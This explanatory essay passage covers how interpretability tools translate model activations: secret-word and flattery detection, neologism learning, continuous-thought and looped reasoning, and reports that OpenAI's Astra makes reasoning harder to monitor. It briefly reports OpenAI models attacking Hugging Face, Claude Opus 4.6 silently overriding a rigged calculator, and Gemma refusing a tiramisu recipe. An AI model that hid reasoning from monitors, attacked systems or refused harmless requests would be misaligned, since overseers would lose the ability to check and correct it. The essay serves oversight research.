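The confidence figures that the oracles wrote were useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Another gave 100 per cent to both a right and a wrong answer about a model hiding the word "blue", while agreement among samples gave the right answer 75 per cent and the wrong one 10 per cent. The oracle's probabilities contain information about its uncertainty that isn't in its text.

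An oracle's written answers can also leave out information that its word probabilities contain. When the oracles wrote freely, they were right 22 to 43 per cent of the time. Most of their wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which were not among the 20 words. When Torrielli and colleagues compared the probabilities of the 20 words instead, accuracy rose to between 53 and 65 per cent. Bauer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an oracle had to detect whether a model was flattering its user. Its yes-or-no answers were right only half the time because it usually said no, but the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" separated the two cases with a score of 0.83.

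Agreement between samples can also be used to filter answers. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed. They kept 19 per cent of the answers, and 94 per cent of those were right, compared with 47 per cent of all answers. But checking agreement can only reveal that a verbaliser is guessing, not that it has lost a distinction. A verbaliser that merged 11, 12 and 1 o'clock would write "top" for all three every time and appear completely certain.

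Researchers can also change the model to make gaps easier to detect. Dingeto added a training objective that keeps chosen facts readable by simple probes, so that a description's claims about those facts can be checked. In a small language model, Pythia-160M, a probe scored true claims above false ones 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without this training. The verbaliser still stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. The method also covers only facts chosen in advance, so it can miss a gap that nobody has thought of.

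### The case for new words

Merging happens because a language has too few words, so one remedy is to add some. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and AI systems need new words, or neologisms, for concepts that only one side has. They assume that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. The evidence for this is strong for some game-playing systems but less clear for language models.

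They argue that words survive when they are general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. A complete account of a network's circuits would be too detailed to be useful in this way, while tests of its outputs reveal too little about how it works. New words can also combine with existing ones, and they may keep researchers from reading too much into a familiar label. For example, OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron" that tracked sentiment in text fairly well. A new name would remind researchers that what the neuron tracks may differ from what people mean by sentiment.

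Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that English may be able to describe any concept without new words if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions make communication difficult. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house each time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This seems right, but it is an argument about convenience. On the ring, "top, left" identifies 11 o'clock just as exactly as a new word would. New words matter more when a description has to cover hundreds of things in 500 tokens.

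### Teaching a model a new word

Neologism learning teaches a word to a model as follows:

1. Add a token such as "~short" to the model's vocabulary, and start its row in the embedding matrix as a copy of the row for a neutral word.
2. Add "Give me a ~short answer" to a set of ordinary questions. For each question, provide one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Freeze the rest of the model and adjust only the new row, so that the model becomes more likely to give the first kind of response.
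4. Ask the model what the new word means.
5. Put its definition in the prompt in place of the new word, and check whether the model behaves in the same way.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, give the loss for step 3. Let *a* be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, and *b* the same amount for the other response. Then

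loss = −log σ(β(*a* − *b*)) − log σ(β*a*)

where σ(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*u*) and β is 0.2. The first term rewards the model for preferring the right response, and the second keeps that response from becoming less likely. At the start, *a* and *b* are 0 and the loss is 1.39. If *a* rises to 5 and *b* falls to −5, the loss drops to 0.44.

Training changes only 4,096 numbers in Mistral 7B, the model Park and colleagues used. The model processes prompts without the new word exactly as before.

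Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a new word for controlling length, which replaces "ensure" in requests such as "Ensure that the response is at least 600 words". In their test, the original model, from Google's Gemma family, never met the length limits. With the new word, many of its responses did.

They also trained a word for diversity and tested it on a game in which Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within ten tries 69 per cent of the time. Gemma strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even with 100 tries it would have found the number only about 20 per cent of the time. With the new word, its guesses varied much more and its success rate rose substantially.

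Both words taught the model a human concept. To learn a concept from the model instead, the researchers trained a word on the responses that Gemma itself had scored highest. When they asked for "extremely" good responses by this standard, Gemma scored its responses 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for "extremely not" good responses, the average was 3.2, and Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu on safety grounds. A person can learn something from this about what Gemma counts as a bad answer.

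### Asking the model for a definition

Steps 4 and 5 come from Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. In an early experiment, they trained a word that made Gemma-3-4B answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms. One suggestion, "lack", looked like a mistake, but adding "Give me a lack answer" to prompts cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for tiramisu produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

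Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because models, unlike people, treat it as a request for brevity. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about this work, notes that asking in plain English for a "single-sentence" answer does not produce the same terse tone. So "lack" was a better translation than "single-sentence", at least for these models.

The researchers then tested seven concepts. For each, they measured how far a prompt moved the model from its usual behaviour (0 per cent) to the behaviour in the training examples (100 per cent). They compared the new word with the best single-word synonym the model gave, and with a longer definition based on its answers to 12 questions:

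| Concept | New word | Longer definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Models can therefore often define a word they learned only from examples. Longer definitions did much better than single words, just as two words describe the ring better than one. But a definition can leave out most of what a word does, as the word for frequent use of "like" shows.

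The longer definitions are weaker evidence than they look, because Gemma didn't write them alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more powerful model, turned Gemma's answers into a prompt, and those answers could demonstrate the concept as well as describe it. If Gemma flattered the questioner while describing the new word, Gemini could have noticed the flattery without relying on the description. The researchers also chose the seven concepts themselves, so the test doesn't show that a model can define a concept people don't already have.

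A harder concept, "responses that a stronger Gemini model would find more probable", has no everyday name. Gemma gave such responses 67 per cent of the time when its prompt contained a new word for the concept, and 28 per cent of the time when it contained five examples instead. The new word also worked in combination with words for short answers and for answers with many numbers, though less reliably.

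Park and colleagues had mixed results with Mistral. Their word "~short" cut the average response from 303 words to 53, but an ordinary English instruction cut it to 55. Their word for answers suited to children achieved 69 per cent of the intended change, against 86 per cent for an English instruction. That fell to 23 per cent when they used both new words together. When they asked Mistral to define a new word, it sometimes produced made-up words, such as "poornessily". They suspect these were failed attempts to write the new token.

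A trained token may also do little by itself. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared a new token with the English name of a reckless trait, before any further training of the model. The English name raised the odds of a reckless answer by a factor of at least 55. The token raised them by a factor of at most about 5 in a Qwen model and did not raise them in a Gemma model. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody yet knows when a model can describe what it has learned in this way.

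### Naming without explaining

Suppose researchers call the state at 11 o'clock "blick". A description that contains "blick" is exact, but a reader who has never seen the word learns only that the state has a name. Šekrst and Geld would say that the word identifies the state without explaining it.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, but they argue that a name makes a concept easier to learn about, as long as it is not too far beyond what people already know. They borrow this condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that learners make progress on things they can do with help but not yet alone. For example, top grandmasters were better placed than beginners to learn AlphaZero's ideas. People can also use a name to test a concept in new sentences, such as by asking for an answer that is both short and "good" in Gemma's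 sense.

This reply is convincing for words that people go on to use and test. But while a model acquires a new word as soon as training has set its row of numbers, people can't read those numbers and have to learn the word from its effects. Until they do, the word resembles the private codes that a verbaliser and reconstructor can develop. "Lack" is an intermediate case, because at least two models share its unusual meaning but people had to discover it by experiment.

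### Examples, formulas, plots and causal descriptions

Since a synonym can't explain "blick", the simplest option is to show examples, such as several texts in which the time is 11 o'clock. Examples can teach a concept that nobody can define, as the chess puzzles may have done. But they usually fit more than one rule. If all the texts are set before noon, a reader might conclude that "blick" means "morning". How well examples work also depends on the learner. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a concept in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it quite well, but Gemma-3-4B did far worse than it did with a trained word.

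A formula can cover cases missing from the examples. On the ring, hour *k* is at the point (sin 30*k*°, cos 30*k*°), and moving forward *n* hours adds 30*n* degrees. This gives all twelve states and the distances between them, so a reader could work out that "blick" is next to 12 o'clock. But the same formula would fit months equally well, so prose has to state that the ring represents hours. A verbaliser that can write exact numbers can also invent them, and readers may trust a false "11:00" more than a vague "top".

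A plot shows the ring at a glance, even to someone who doesn't know what it represents or which formula to try. But a flat picture must leave out most of an activation's dimensions. Seen from the side, the ring looks like a vertical line on which 11 and 1 o'clock coincide. A plot can therefore merge different states without any visible sign, just as a word can.

A causal description gives a state's effects. For the ring, one might be that moving the state forward three steps shifts the hour the model names forward by three. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues combined causal evidence with prose to study a mistake by Claude Opus 4.6. They gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and used that instead of the calculator's result.

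To check this, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how much each feature contributes to an answer. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model processed the problem, and the model relied more on this earlier answer than on the calculator's result. With the prose as a guide to what to look for, the researchers could use the graph to form a testable account of how the parts were connected.

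Causal descriptions can also be too coarse. Steering Opus from "reward" towards "penalty" made it choose odd numbers more often, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the state responsible could be a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer. All three would respond to the steering in the same way, so "raises the chance of an odd number" is true of each, just as "top" is true of three different hours.

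## Reasoning that does not pass through words

Language models usually solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Anyone can read this text, called the chain of thought, without translating activations. It leaves out some of what happens inside the network, but an ordinary model's design forces much of a long calculation to pass through it. Some newer designs relax this requirement, so more of the reasoning exists only as activations.

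### Why ordinary models have to write things down

Each layer of a transformer takes its input from the layer below, at the current position and at earlier ones, and nothing flows from a higher layer back to a lower one. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of steps that each depend on the one before can therefore be at most 60 layers long. To continue the chain, the model has to produce a token, whose vector enters at the bottom and passes through all 60 layers again.

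To multiply 17 by 24, a model might write "17 × 20 = 340" and "17 × 4 = 68", then add the results. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares these steps to the working people jot down for a hard maths problem.

Some information does not pass through words. The J-space experiments showed that a model can compute an unspoken step such as "spider" in a single pass. When it later processes "340", its attention heads can also retrieve activations from the positions where it did the multiplication. But activations retrieved from one layer enter the layer above, so fewer layers remain to process them. The first layer always starts from tokens alone. A calculation thousands of layers long therefore has to pass through tokens repeatedly, which keeps the states of ordinary reasoning models close to language.

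### Feeding the vector back

In 2024 Hao and colleagues took the token out of this cycle with a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, describe how it changes the next input. If TF(*h*₁, …, *h*ₜ) is the final vector that the transformer computes from all the inputs so far, and *W* is the unembedding matrix, then:

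ordinary model: *h*ₜ₊₁ = embedding of a token drawn from softmax(*W* · TF(*h*₁, …, *h*ₜ))

Coconut: *h*ₜ₊₁ = TF(*h*₁, …, *h*ₜ)

After a set number of these continuous thoughts, a special token makes the model answer in words.

*Reflections on Neuralese* describes an experiment in which GPT-2 learned to use such vectors and did roughly as well with a third to a tenth as many reasoning steps. The post argues that the vectors are useful only because they carry information that choosing a token would destroy, so reading them as tokens misses it. This is true of reading off a single token, but the full list of token scores may preserve much more, as a search problem shows.

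### Following every branch at once

Zhu and colleagues studied a puzzle about points joined by one-way links. The model receives the links, a starting point and two possible destinations, and has to identify which destination can be reached from the starting point.

Suppose the links are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E and F→G, the start is A, and the destinations are E and G. A model that reasons in words might go to B, continue to D, find a dead end and have to turn back. A continuous thought can follow both branches together. In the network that Zhu and colleagues constructed, each point has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and the thought after *c* steps is

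thought(*c*) = (1/√*n*) · (sum of the vectors for the *n* points within *c* steps of the start)

The starting thought is the vector for A. After one step, the thought is 0.58 times the sum of the vectors for A, B and C. The two-layer network then takes the next step as follows:

1. The first layer copies the start and end of every link to a marker that follows the link in the prompt.
2. In the second layer, the thought attends to the links whose starting points it contains. These are A→B, A→C, B→D and C→E, which get nearly a quarter of the attention each. F→G gets a little too, say 1 per cent, because softmax never gives exactly zero.
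3. The layer adds the end of each link to the thought, in proportion to the attention.
4. The feed-forward block sets every weight below a threshold to 0 and every other weight to 1. The network then scales the vector back to length 1.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought after one step | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After attention | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.01 |
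| Thought after two steps | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

To answer, the network compares the weights of the two destinations. E has 0.45 and G has 0, so it answers E.

The number of thoughts needed depends on the greatest distance between two connected points, which is always less than the number of points. The best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that reasons in words takes on the order of *n*² steps for *n* points. For 100 points, that is about 10,000 steps, compared with fewer than 100 thoughts. Nobody has proved that reasoning in words must take that many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question to future work.

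### Whether a list of branches is a translation

For the constructed network, the short English phrase "A, B, C, D and E, equally" is a complete translation of the last thought, which no single token could convey. Anyone who has this list and the vectors for the points can rebuild the thought exactly, with an FVE of 1.

However, the thought is only a set of points, without the links between them. If the links had been B→E and C→D instead of B→D and C→E, every thought would have been the same, so the thought can't show whether the route to E goes through B or C. That information is in the prompt, which the network uses at each step. Even a full translation of the vector would therefore leave out part of the reasoning, much as the sum of a sentence's word vectors doesn't show who did what to whom.

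In trained networks the points have unequal weights, but these can't safely be read as probabilities. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) explains that a point reached by two links collects attention from both, so it can outweigh a point that is just as likely to lead to the goal. A list that gave B twice the weight of C could therefore record the state exactly and still mislead a reader into thinking the model assigns B a higher probability.

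### What researchers could read in a trained model

*Reasoning by Superposition* also tested whether training produces such thoughts. A two-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers was trained on puzzles that take three or four steps to solve. It solved nearly all of them using continuous thoughts. A model of the same size that wrote out its reasoning solved about 75 per cent, and a 12-layer model that also wrote out its reasoning solved 83 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

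To read the thoughts, the researchers took the dot product of each thought with the vector for each point. Points within reach scored much higher than points out of reach. Points on the frontier, which are exactly as many steps from the start as the model has taken, scored higher still, and those on the correct path scored highest. The attention that the model paid to links showed a similar pattern:

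| Where the link starts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of reach | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Within reach | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| On the frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| On the frontier and the correct path | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

By the fourth step, the difference in scores between reachable and unreachable links is small compared with the variation within each group. An observer could probably still pick out the correct path from these scores, but would have trouble listing everywhere the search had been. The trained model's thoughts look more like a ranking of current candidates than the evenly weighted list in the theory.

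The training examples showed only the correct path, yet the other frontier points still had raised weights. A second model, trained on a random frontier point at each step, was just as accurate, and its thoughts looked similar.

*Emergence of Superposition* offers an explanation for why a continuous thought can keep more than one branch. Let μ measure how strongly a thought favours links that start from points it contains. A point reached by two such links scores 2μ, and a point reached by one scores μ. After a softmax, the first outweighs the second by a factor of e^μ. At μ = 1 this factor is about 2.7, so both branches survive. At μ = 5 it is about 150, and the second branch almost disappears. Zhu and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that training with continuous thoughts raises μ at first but then keeps it bounded. In many earlier analyses of transformers without continuous thoughts,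 the corresponding number kept growing.

The dot products and attention scores are only correlations. To test whether the decoded points determine the answer, one could subtract the vector for E from a thought, add the vector for G, and see whether the answer changes. It would change in the constructed network, by design, but one would have to run the experiment to find out whether it does in a trained network.

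The puzzle was also unusually easy to decode, because every point had its own token and the researchers knew which points to look for. In a mathematical proof, a branch might be a half-formed idea that has no token. Dot products with token vectors could then reveal little, even if the thought worked just as well. These dot products also don't show what else a vector of 768 numbers contains.

### Running the same layers again

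Recurrent depth, the other departure from written reasoning, keeps the tokens but allows more calculation between them. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Suppose a model has two layers at the bottom, a block of six in the middle, and two at the top. If it runs the middle block four times, its activations pass through 28 layers, but it stores weights for only ten.

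The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) explains how a looped transformer differs from a network that carries a hidden state through a whole text. A looped transformer passes nothing from one position to the next beyond what ordinary attention passes. Its reasoning therefore has to return to a token after a limited number of loops, whereas Coconut can produce one vector after another without any words in between. The limit does not hold if the early loops at a new token can read the results of late loops at earlier tokens, because a line of reasoning can then continue across many tokens without passing through the words.

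Huginn, a research model, was trained with around 32 loops and can run with 64. Its developers plotted how a token's activation moves from loop to loop, and found that the model rotates shapes in activation space when it calculates with numbers. This resembles the method of the clock-arithmetic network, but the plots alone don't prove that Huginn relies on the rotation to calculate.

Looping could make some states easier to translate. The same layers must process the output of every loop, so the activations after the third and fourth loops presumably share a format, and one dictionary might work for both. A similar guess in the forum post is that 32 layers run twice would be slightly easier to monitor than 64 separate layers.

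### The reports about Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique in OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, would make the model reveal less of its "thinking". According to Hashim, an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development had identified the technique as recurrent depth.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the computation depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the use of recurrence. Kahn (2026), *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reports that OpenAI researchers said the company limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm the use of recurrence, but the forum post attributes this detail to The Information,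 and the statement it quotes from Pachocki mentions only depth.

A looped model still produces tokens and can write out its reasoning, as Astra does. Its final answer therefore doesn't have to be its only output in natural language, although Kahn describes it that way.

OpenAI's later statements neither confirm nor rule out a recurrent architecture. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, doesn't mention recurrence in its section on training. It reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, but that OpenAI has seen no evidence of hidden reasoning encoded in the written text. Three days later, in the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki wrote that the company can rely less and less on reading chains of thought, partly because better pretraining had made models much smarter "even without using verbalized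 reasoning at all". The essay doesn't mention recurrent depth. If Pachocki is right, some of the models' reasoning would be shifting out of words even without a new architecture.

Several experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and called for an industry standard. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that written reasoning had been one of the few ways to reconstruct an incident in July, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether Astra's depth was a setting that OpenAI could easily turn up. Huginn shows that depth can be turned up in a small model, but running many loops may not be practical in a large one.

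It is also unclear whether a factor of two is reassuring. The forum post cites an uncertain estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double the length of the tasks it can do without writing anything down. At that rate, doubling the layers would allow tasks about six times as long, although repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

Researchers disagree about how much unwritten calculation is too much. Fabien Roger proposes that a model relies primarily on text as long as it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through words. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so this would permit about 250 passes in a row. Geoffrey Irving considers such limits far too loose, because experts on circuit complexity say that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule out much. How closely a model's reasoning stays to language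 is therefore a matter of degree, and a model that writes in English may still do a lot of calculation between words.

### Tokens as a way to correct errors

One reason to expect neural networks to keep reasoning in words is that long calculations need a way to remove errors. Suppose each continuous thought has length 1 and each step adds an error of length 0.01 in a random direction. Random errors partly cancel, so the total grows with the square root of the number of steps. It reaches about 0.1 after 100 steps and about 1, the length of the thought itself, after 10,000.

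Choosing a token at each step removes small errors in the final vector, because the next input is exactly that token's row in the embedding table. Digital telephone relays remove noise in the same way. They classify each incoming pulse as a 0 or a 1 and send on a clean copy, whereas an analogue amplifier boosts the noise along with the signal.

Sometimes the noise is large enough to produce the wrong token. But the mistake is then a word at a particular place in the text, so the model can read it later and try another branch. When a vector of 4,096 numbers is slightly wrong, nothing marks where the error is.

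This argument mainly applies to long chains of continuous thoughts. Errors have little time to build up within a single pass, so ordinary layers can exchange vectors without rounding them to words. A looped model that writes a token every few loops also clears its small errors each time it writes one. Even a long chain may be safe if each step shrinks the errors it receives. For example, if every step halves the existing error before adding 0.01, the total never exceeds 0.02.

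Error correction doesn't require English either. In the graph search, the feed-forward block removes the trace of G and makes the other weights equal again without producing a token. Without this correction, the next step could follow links from G, which the search never reached. Seven points can form 128 different sets, and the block can restore any of them as cleanly as a token could, although most have no single-word name.

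The need to correct errors is therefore a reason to expect activations to have separate, repeatable states, something like a vocabulary. It is a much weaker reason to expect that vocabulary to match human words. One proposal based on this argument would cut a model's list of tokens from about 100,000 to 500 or 1,000, so that the model has to build its own language by combining tokens. Its reasoning would then consist entirely of discrete symbols, but people would still have to find out what they meant.
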